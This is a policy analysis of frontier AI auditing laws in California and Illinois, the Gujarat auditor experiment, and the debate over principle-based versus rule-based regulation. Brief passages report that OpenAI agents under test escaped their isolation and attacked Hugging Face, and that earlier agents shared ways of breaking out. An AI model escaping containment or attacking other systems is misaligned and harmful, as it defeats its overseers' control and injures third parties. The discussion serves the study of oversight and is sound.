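AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An audit under Illinois's SB 315 might count, because it would examine many of the controls that SB 53 requires. But AB 1405 does not affect audits that other statutes already require before it takes effect, and an auditor could argue that the Illinois audit is one of them.

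| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| Who may do it? | Any competent firm with no financial interest in the developer | Auditors the state designates | From 2029, only registered auditors |
| What does the auditor judge against? | The developer's framework and the other duties in Section 10 | Measures and methods the auditor proposes when it applies | "Widely recognized industry standards", where appropriate ones exist |
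| What becomes public? | A summary and a redacted report | The state's criteria for choosing auditors | The auditor's registration details; the report goes to the client |

SB 813 began as a much stronger bill. Its first version, available in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the Attorney General license private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, the law would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a later version would have had a state commission write criteria for auditors, including a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard".

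The first version would have let private certifiers decide most of what the duty of care required, and the second would have left much of that to the state. In the enacted version, auditors propose their own methods and the state evaluates the auditors. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that follows criteria identified under the law is relevant but "not conclusive." Courts already give technical standards much the same weight.

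### What an auditor judges against

An auditor has to compare what a company did with what it should have done. If a developer promises that outside experts will spend at least 200 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards before each release, its auditor can add up the hours on their timesheets. If the developer promises only "adequate safeguards", the auditor has to decide which attacks the safeguards should withstand, how often they may fail, and how long experts should have spent testing them.

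In Kaplow's terms, the first auditor applies a rule, while the second gives a standard its content after the developer has acted, as a court does in his model. Two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the second developer, but probably not about the first. Even the first auditor needs some judgment, because if the experts worked for 190 hours, someone has to decide whether the company "substantially complied".

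Illinois auditors will find both kinds of promise, because each developer writes its own framework. They will also have to assess whether a company has "empowered" the senior staff responsible for safety. The Act gives no criteria for this, so one auditor might look for a seat on the board and another for the authority to stop a release.

A company with a vague framework can pass an audit more easily, since the auditor will struggle to point to anything it failed to do. Audits may therefore strengthen the incentive to write vaguely. In the earlier example of a promise to delay dangerous releases, the company stopped making the precise promise once breaking it would cost more than $30 million. If breaking it costs $20 million without an audit and $40 million with one, because the audit exposes broken promises, the company will switch to the vague version and get a clean report.

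An auditor could resist this by reporting that a promise was too vague to test. AB 1405 helps by requiring registered auditors to describe the limits of an audit, including matters they did not assess and gaps in the evidence. The Illinois Act requires a description of the method and the information reviewed, but does not separately require a list of what the auditor could not judge.

President Trump and six technology companies also endorsed outside auditors in the voluntary accord they signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor would still need criteria for judging the controls, and no court can enforce the accord if the companies choose undemanding criteria.

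### How audits change the costs

Audits change the cost comparison because auditors apply a duty far more often than courts do. In the example used for SB 1047, a court decided one case about every 21 years, while auditors reviewing eight developers annually would apply the duty eight times a year.

Suppose again that shared criteria for "adequate testing" would cost $20 million more to write than the vague phrase. Without them, each court case costs an extra $5 million, and each audit costs an extra $1 million because the auditor has to work out what "adequate" means. These figures are invented, and they leave out the cost of legal advice.

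| Who applies the duty | How often | Extra cost per year without shared criteria | Time for the criteria to pay for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Once in 21 years | About $0.24m | 84 years |
| Auditors | Eight times a year | $8m | 2.5 years |

So a duty that comes up too rarely in court to justify a rule may justify one once auditors apply it every year. But the criteria have to last. If the state spent $4 million a year revising them, they would break even after five years. At $8 million a year they would never break even, because each year's revision would cost as much as the criteria saved.

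Auditors can also reuse their own work. If three firms did all the audits and each spent $3 million once to work out its criteria, they would spend $9 million in total, less than half of what the state would spend. The firms could also revise their criteria without asking a legislature. Private criteria may well be the cheapest way to make the duty precise, but each firm's would be different, and developers could choose between them.

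California's choice to regulate the auditors also costs money. In 2025 the Government Operations Agency estimated that a programme to enrol AI auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, and the programme covers auditors of many kinds of AI. A similar scheme for frontier developers alone should cost less, but the state would still have to fund it every year.

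### How a habit becomes a rule

In the economic model, developers made about 94 decisions on average before a first judgment settled what the standard required. An audit produces something like a judgment within about a year. Illinois also requires the published report to explain the auditor's method, so other companies can read everything in it that the developer doesn't redact.

A developer's framework might promise "sufficient time" for testing, leaving its auditor to decide how many days that means. The auditor could adopt the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as enough for most evaluations, and explain this in its report. A second auditor, who may one day have to defend its own judgment, could do the same. Developers would start to plan for 20 business days, and after a few years the number would work as a rule, though the Illinois legislature never enacted it.

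This would bring much of the predictability of a rule without a long drafting process. Auditors' criteria differ from a court's precedents, though, because the developer picks the auditor. If one firm wants 20 days of testing and another accepts five, a developer in a hurry can hire the second, and the lenient reading may spread. A court could reject the practice later, as *The T.J. Hooper* shows, but probably only after an accident.

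Private bodies that set criteria in this way aren't subject to most of the checks on lawmakers. They don't have to publish drafts or answer objections, and voters can't remove them. AB 1405 goes further and lets licensed accountants meet its requirements on reports and independence by following the professional rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, a private association. That saves California the work of writing its own rules for them, but the association can change its rules without asking the state.

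ARI, a policy group that wants binding federal requirements, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government should set the criteria and keep the final authority to enforce them. ARI says no independent private market for checking AI developers exists yet, so the government should do the checking first and gradually hand it over to approved private firms if a healthy market develops.

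That would keep the criteria public, but the government would have to find expert staff, and officials would have to do the drafting that Illinois has avoided. ARI also claims that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. This fairly describes the three state laws, but the EU AI Act does require developers to mitigate systemic risks.

A representative of the California Chamber of Commerce raised a different objection, calling AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards, according to a hearing report by Citizen Portal. She warned that a registry without such standards would promote audits of questionable quality. The final wording partly accommodates this objection, since it requires auditors to follow recognised technical standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The objection is at least as strong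 against Illinois, which has no registry and will require audits a year before California's registration duty begins.

### When the audited company pays

The best evidence on auditors hired by the companies they audit comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Under a 1996 scheme, highly polluting plants there must hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the plant's pollution and reports to the state regulator.

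The scheme had strict safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet auditors and plants both said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors had probably never taken them.

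Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two regions that had to have this kind of audit. They chose half the plants in each region at random and made four changes for them:

- each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random;
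- a central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit;
- an independent technical agency repeated some of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, and auditors knew that the chance of this was 20 percent;
- in the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their readings were.

At the other plants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. With the four changes, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, which implies a rate of roughly 6 percent. Even auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more honestly under the changed incentives.

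Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants with the new arrangement, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the improvement. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

They introduced the four changes as a package, so they could not tell which mattered most. Weaker evidence, from outside the randomized comparison, suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

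| | Gujarat, usual arrangement | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | The experiment, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool, at a flat fee | The developer, whatever the result |
| Who repeats the auditor's work | Hardly anyone | A technical agency, by surprise | Nobody, unless the state chooses to |

The Illinois scheme looks more like Gujarat's usual arrangement than the experimental one, and it does not limit how many consecutive years an auditor may keep a client. A firm that audits three of the eight developers would lose a third of that business if one left. But a published report by a well-known firm attracts more scrutiny than a factory's pollution readings, and Illinois protects developers' safety staff who report violations to the state.

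Illinois could copy parts of the experiment fairly easily. It already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the Act, so the legislature could collect audit fees in the same way. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because few firms have the expertise and developers would have to reveal their secrets to an auditor they had not chosen.

California's independence rules are stricter in some respects. An auditor may not review its own work, so an organisation that tested a model for a developer could not later audit that test. It also may not assign to an audit anyone who worked for the client on the matter in the previous 12 months. But lawmakers weakened the rule on taking jobs with clients. Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, while the final text only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job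 with the client during the audit.

Gujarat's auditors misreported pollution even though the limits were numbers that left them nothing to interpret. The precise limits did make it possible to catch them, because a second agency could take the same reading and compare the two. Nobody could check an opinion on "adequate safeguards" that way, since a second auditor who disagreed might have a different view of what was adequate.

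### Checking what is easy to check

This advantage of precise criteria can also distort an audit. An auditor who expects others to review its work will prefer questions with clear answers, such as whether the company published its framework on time or whether a manager signed the risk assessment. Developers will then spend money on the records that auditors check, and a company with poor safeguards could pass every year because its records are excellent.

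Such an audit could miss a failure like the escape of OpenAI's agents before the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor could confirm that a company had a written policy on isolating its tests, and that staff had followed each step, without learning whether the isolation would hold against a very capable model. Someone would have to try to break the isolation to find out.

The Illinois Act gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. It does not expressly entitle them to test a model or attack a company's systems, whereas the European Commission can demand the same access that a developer's own employees have. Illinois developers may restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on the company's premises. Those limits protect model weights and trade secrets, but they make it harder for anyone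 to repeat an auditor's work.

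## A proposal to set precision practice by practice: from principles to rules

Illinois will soon have auditors checking developers' safety frameworks, although there is no agreement on what a good framework contains. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that legislators instead start with a few broad duties and regulators closely watch how developers meet them. More detailed law would follow as good practice became clearer.

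Most of the five authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. They revised the paper in August 2025, but it still describes the laws and models of July 2024, before California's SB 53 and the final EU Code of Practice. The events of 2025 and 2026 therefore offer a partial test of its advice.

### Principles and three levels of law

Schuett and colleagues use "principle" for roughly what Kaplow calls a standard. "AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, while a requirement to test models by following a named protocol is a rule. For Kaplow, a court or agency gives a standard its content after someone has acted, but for Schuett and colleagues, the company gives a principle its content when it decides how to comply. A regulator then checks whether the company's decision fits the principle.

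The regulator can make that check before a model's release, so it can apply a closely supervised principle without waiting for an accident. SB 1047's duty of care, by contrast, would have led to civil penalties mainly after harm or an imminent threat.

Schuett and colleagues place each requirement on a spectrum between principles and rules, because the right amount of detail can differ between two duties in the same law and can change over time. They also distinguish three levels of detail: legislation, agency regulations, and technical standards. For example, a statute might require adequate security, an agency might require encryption, and a technical standard might specify the key length.

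Each level of regulation, from legislation down to technical standards, normally adds detail to the one above it. Under a principle-based approach, though, even the technical standards would add only a little. A legislature therefore does not settle how precise the obligations should be by leaving the detail to experts, because it may be too early for anyone to write it.

### How to place a requirement

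Policymakers would start by asking how specific a requirement should be at most. Schuett and colleagues give them four questions:

- **How well do people understand the risk?** A rule aimed at a poorly understood risk may fail to reduce it, or may burden companies for no reason.
- **Is it clear what behaviour would reduce the risk?** If it isn't, a rule may require the wrong thing.
- **How important is legal certainty?** Certainty usually favours rules, though a long list of technical requirements can also be expensive to follow.
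- **Do companies' incentives match the law's purpose?** Companies that share the purpose will probably interpret a principle sensibly. Otherwise the law needs more detail or closer supervision.

Policymakers would then ask who should write the detail. They would consider which body has the expertise and information, which can update its text most easily, and whose incentives fit the law's purpose. A technical-standards body dominated by industry might write lenient requirements, for example, while a regulator that cared only about avoiding accidents might ignore lost innovation. Policymakers would also ask whether the body that delegates the work can supervise it or take it back.

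The questions are unweighted, so two officials could answer them identically and still choose different levels of detail. Schuett and colleagues call the framework "a rather coarse tool" and admit substantial uncertainty about many of their placements.

### Nine practices

Schuett and colleagues tried the framework on nine safety practices that the UK government had listed before its 2023 AI Safety Summit, treating these voluntary practices as if they were legal requirements.

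| Practice | How specific for now | Main reason | Who should add detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scaling policies, which tie safeguards to a model's abilities | Rather abstract | Experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate | Companies, with regulators overseeing their policies |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming | Rather abstract | The science is young, and the best methods differ between models | Companies |
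| Reporting on models and sharing information | Quite specific | Governments know roughly what to ask for | Regulators |
| Security, including protection of model weights | In the middle | Experts know a lot about security but less about attacks specific to AI | Regulators and technical-standards bodies, with national security experts |
| Ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities | Fairly specific for software flaws, less so for flaws in models | Software companies already have good schemes to copy | Regulators for software; standards bodies and companies do more for models |
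| Identifiers of AI-generated material, such as watermarks | Rather specific, except for new problems such as AI agents | Other fields have technical standards to adapt | Technical-standards bodies, drawing on companies' expertise |
| Research on AI risks | Relatively abstract | Researchers disagree about priorities and methods | Government institutes for broad areas, researchers for methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | The most effective techniques keep changing | Technical-standards bodies for objectives, companies for methods |
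| Checking training data | Quite abstract | Nobody fully understands which data create risks | Technical-standards bodies may recommend methods |

Reporting is the clearest candidate for rules. Regulators in many industries collect information, and AI companies already publish model cards, short documents describing a model and its limits. Companies may also want to withhold information to protect their intellectual property, so they would probably give little detail unless the rules required it.

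Legislatures have since written exact deadlines for reports. They found it much harder to define which incidents to report. Schuett and colleagues were therefore right about the form and timing of reports, but they may have been too optimistic in thinking that the categories of information were clear, at least for accidents.

Schuett and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about capability scaling policies. Under such a policy, a company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, commits to test for them, sets out the safeguards that would then apply, and commits to pause if it cannot put those safeguards in place. They thought that many of the risks were poorly understood and that work on setting thresholds for dangerous abilities had only begun. The policies might also need to change faster than a legislature, agency or standards body could change them.

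*From Principles to Rules* still recommends legislation at least as specific as the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, which include setting thresholds for intolerable risk and deciding what to do if a model exceeds them. California's ten framework topics include thresholds, but none plainly requires a company to explain what it will do if it can't keep a model within them.

Evaluation requirements should stay abstract at all three levels, including in NIST guidance, because evaluations depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do. The best elicitation method can differ a lot between models, and a company's staff know their own model best.

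The EU code is more specific. It requires elicitation to match what a likely misuser could manage, but lets companies choose the method. Schuett and colleagues recommended something similar for misuse, where a technical standard might specify how well a model must resist attempts to bypass its safeguards. A legal objective of this kind for evaluations proved possible sooner than they expected.

Security falls between reporting and evaluations. Good protection depends on how each company has built its systems, and researchers were still unsure which attacks specific to AI would work. But national security experts already knew how to defend secrets against foreign governments, and specialists had drafted fairly prescriptive guidelines for protecting model weights. The EU code also takes a middle position, listing protections but letting a company replace any of them with another measure that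 achieves the same objective.

### Three steps and seven assumptions

Schuett and colleagues recommend three steps for the early years. Legislators would require developers to follow high-level principles, with rules only where good practice is already clear. Regulators and independent third parties would supervise compliance closely. Governments would also urgently hire and train the people needed to do this.

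Supervision would involve much more than reading published frameworks. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the model is safe enough. Regulators would need the power to correct a company's practices, and some might work permanently in developers' offices. The three American state laws are a poor test of the whole proposal because they let companies work out the details of broad duties but give officials little power to judge the result.

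The recommendations depend on seven assumptions:

- people understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks are changing quickly;
- many safety practices are still at an early stage;
- developers are best placed to invent better ones;
- developers' incentives do not match the public interest;
- regulators have limited expertise and information;
- regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules;
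- developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if any of these claims is wrong. The last two and the one about early-stage practices are the most open to challenge.

### Can developers cope with uncertainty?

Schuett and colleagues think so because only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and those companies have millions of customers and are worth billions. The leading developers still seem able to afford lawyers, as they did in 2024.

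A company that has the money to handle legal uncertainty may still respond to it badly. Craswell and Calfee showed that vague requirements can lead companies to take too much care or too little, and Schuett and colleagues themselves list both as drawbacks of principles. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it resolved an ambiguity in its own framework in its favour. Meta gave legal uncertainty as one reason for refusing to sign the EU code. These cases don't prove that vague law made anyone less safe, but they are a reason not to treat a company's wealth as evidence that it will interpret a principle well.

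The assumption also depends on which developers the law covers. Epoch AI expects many more models to exceed California's compute threshold in the coming years, and some of their developers may be much smaller than OpenAI. A principle-based law would need something like California's revenue test to avoid imposing its most open-ended duties on companies that could not afford the advice needed to interpret them.

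### Can regulators judge what they cannot write?

Schuett and colleagues argue that an official can assess a company's safety practices much more easily than she could design them. This is plausible for many tasks. A building inspector, for example, can spot a missing fire exit without being able to design the building. Regulators can also ask outside experts for help.

It is less convincing for evaluations, because of Schuett and colleagues' own argument about elicitation. Suppose a company reports that its model failed to plan a cyberattack in 500 attempts. The official has to decide whether the model lacks the ability or the testers didn't bring it out. If only the company's staff know how to get the best performance from the model, she may be no better able to judge the test than to design it. She would need to run her own tests, with full access to the model and a skilled team.

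In Europe, thirteen outside experts wrote a detailed code in about nine months, which suggests that detail was easier to write than Schuett and colleagues expected, although the experts left the hardest questions about evaluations open. The Commission could not enforce the Act against these developers until August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the Commission can judge their practices well.

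It is also unclear whether the people with the expertise should have the power to judge. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper based on discussions with industry, academics and campaign groups, supports a principles-based law with the technical detail delegated. But it opposes turning the UK's AI Safety Institute into a regulator, because that would undermine its position as a trusted, independent technical body. The AI Safety Institute could still help outsiders assess developers' practices.

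At the time, the government had allocated £400 million to the safety institute until the end of the decade, and £10 million to improve existing regulators' AI skills. Under the arrangement the Tony Blair Institute favours, most of the expertise would therefore be in a body that could not order a company to change anything. A regulator could borrow the institute's staff or rely on its reports, but it would need enough experts of its own to understand them.

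### Are the practices still too young?

The EU code suggests that the right level of precision differs between practices. It specifies the strength of encryption and how often to check who has access to a model's weights, but it names no particular test for dangerous abilities. Companies' own frameworks still used different thresholds in 2026, and OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The case for waiting to set precise rules is therefore still strong for evaluations but weaker for security and reporting.

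The attack on Hugging Face supports the case for principles in another way. The nine practices, as Schuett and colleagues describe them, include security measures to stop people from stealing or leaking a model, but none specifically to stop a model under test from attacking other companies. Rules based closely on that list could have missed this danger, while a duty to keep systems "safe and secure" would have covered it.

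Broad wording alone would not have prevented the attack. Someone would have had to examine OpenAI's test environment beforehand and find that its isolation was too weak. Supervisors working inside the company would have had the best chance, because OpenAI staff already knew that earlier agents had been sharing ways of breaking out.

### What nuclear power shows about the order

Schuett and colleagues point out that law can also move from rules to principles. American regulators at first imposed specific requirements on nuclear power plants to keep the risk of a meltdown acceptably low. These did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and people also found them too burdensome. From the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) moved towards a more principle-based system.

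The history doesn't show that the rules failed because they were rules. The move began more than ten years after the accident, and compliance costs were part of the reason. The NRC also kept many detailed regulations and much of its guidance, so the result was a mixture.

Schuett and colleagues note in a footnote that US nuclear regulators began with more relevant expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology first. With AI, most of the expertise is inside the companies. This difference helps explain why detailed rules came first for reactors and why Schuett and colleagues want principles to come first for AI.

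The experience of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also shows the main difficulty with the proposal by Schuett and colleagues. The NRC loosened its rules after it had built up the expertise and experience to judge how plants managed their risks. An AI regulator would start with principles, which demand the most judgment from officials, when it had the fewest people able to exercise that judgment. Schuett and colleagues recognise this and so call for building capacity urgently. If governments pass the principles but delay the hiring, companies will in practice judge their own compliance.

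An invented example shows how much the timing of a rule matters. Suppose supervising eight developers under a principle costs $15 million a year, while a detailed rule costs $20 million to write and $3 million a year to enforce. A rule written now would be out of date after a year. If officials wait three years, practices will have settled enough for a rule to last five years.

| Approach | Years 1 to 3 | Years 4 to 8 | Total |
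|---|---|---|---|
| Rules throughout | $69m | $35m | $104m |
| Principles, then rules | $45m | $35m | $80m |
| Principles throughout | $45m | $75m | $120m |

Starting with principles is cheapest here unless an early rule would last at least 20 months, but this advantage depends on adequate funding for supervision. If the government spent only $5 million a year on supervision, the total for starting with principles would fall to $50 million. But if the weaker supervision raised the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point, the expected loss would rise by $100 million, far more than the saving.

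The switch to rules may also never happen. Schuett and colleagues expect it as best practices emerge and regulators gain capacity, but they set no date for it and no test for when it should happen. Companies used to a flexible duty will have reason to oppose a stricter one, and politicians may have lost interest. The Tony Blair Institute asked the UK government for a clear timeline for any later bill, but the government's AI update of September 2026 did not list even a first frontier AI bill.

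### More rules sooner

ARI, the policy group that wants binding federal requirements, accepts principles as a starting point but thinks principles alone "seldom make for useful legislative text". Its requirements would penalize developers that fail to evaluate and address serious risks. Developers could advise on the wording, but ARI doesn't trust companies that might benefit from weak oversight to write the rules that bind them.

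ARI also claims that the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. Its summary gives no examples, but Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause and the dispute over OpenAI's framework are consistent with the claim. Both companies gave explanations, and OpenAI denied breaking any commitment. Still, the cases show that a company's own promise does little to restrain it when the company can rewrite or reinterpret that promise.

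Schuett and colleagues agree that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, but they are unsure whether this favours rules or principles. Companies might take advantage of the freedom that a principle gives them, or treat a rule as a box to tick and look for loopholes, as lessees did with the 90 percent limit. Schuett and colleagues conclude that companies need close supervision under either.

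That is a good reply where supervision is strong. Where it is weak, their own comparison of the two forms favours ARI, because they say officials can verify compliance with a rule more easily and cheaply. A regulator with ten staff could check whether eight companies had filed their test results on time, but it could not judge eight safety cases properly. This supports early rules for things a small office can check, such as reports, access records and the use of outside testers, though easier verification doesn't make anyone better at choosing the right test for a dangerous ability.

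The two positions are also closer than their labels suggest. When ARI asks for a "rules-based approach" to deployment, it means a fair and clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a model. One ground for using it would be that the model poses "substantial risks to public safety", which is a standard. A regulator could follow precise steps to apply a broad principle, as the European Commission does.

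A clear procedure would still be valuable. According to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI describes the result as a de facto licensing scheme. Officials may have had good reasons, but companies can't easily plan for such restrictions when no law sets out who decides or on what grounds.

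### Less law of either form

In *Law Proofing the Future*, published in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, law professor Dickinson (2026) opposes most new law written for particular technologies. He would rely mainly on existing general law, such as liability for causing harm, contract law and criminal law, which courts would adapt to AI case by case. He thinks that legislators cannot know enough about a fast-moving technology to regulate it well, and that large companies will shape the resulting laws.

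He objects to giving officials discretion because they have interests of their own. The public blames the Food and Drug Administration if it approves a drug that turns out to be harmful, but hardly anyone can identify the patients who would have benefited from a useful drug that it delayed. Officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious. An AI regulator deciding whether a model was "safe enough" would face similar pressure, although the case for caution is stronger where an accident could kill thousands of people.

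Dickinson's main example of a law that spread beyond its purpose is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 to target hackers and protect government systems, then extended it in 1996 to practically every computer connected to the internet. As ordinary people began using computers all day, the ban on exceeding "authorized access" could arguably cover an employee who checked personal email at work. Prosecutors could choose whom to charge, and companies used the Act in business disputes. The Supreme Court did not narrow it until 2021, by six votes to three.

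This warning is about broad wording, so it applies more to principles than to rules. A principle for frontier developers would be safer in one respect, because it would cover perhaps a dozen large companies, and ordinary people could not break it by accident. But with so few companies, an official could more easily favour one over another. Schuett and colleagues list bias and arbitrary decisions among the dangers of principles, yet they want regulators to have considerable discretion. Requiring regulators to publish reasons for their decisions and giving companies a right of appeal would reduce the danger, though both would slow decisions.

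Schuett and colleagues wrote before Dickinson, but their case against leaving companies to regulate themselves answers part of his argument. They expect competition to make developers spend too little on safety. They also argue that the harm to others might exceed what a developer could pay, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit, and they think democratic governments should have a say in technology that may transform society. The argument about ability to pay is the strongest reply to a defence of ordinary liability. Dickinson's remedy also leaves companies with vague duties, because negligence law is largely a standard.

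His argument about ossification is harder to answer. American agencies have to analyse, consult on and defend new regulations so thoroughly that many avoid writing or updating them. If that is right, an AI agency might never move from principles to rules, or might write a rule and then be unable to change it. Schuett and colleagues would give the detailed work to whichever body can update its text most easily, but they concede that technical-standards bodies can be slow too.

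A legislature could reduce the second danger by making each detailed rule expire after, say, two years unless the agency renewed it. The underlying principle would still bind companies after a rule expired. But renewal would take staff time, and an overstretched agency might let good rules lapse along with bad ones.
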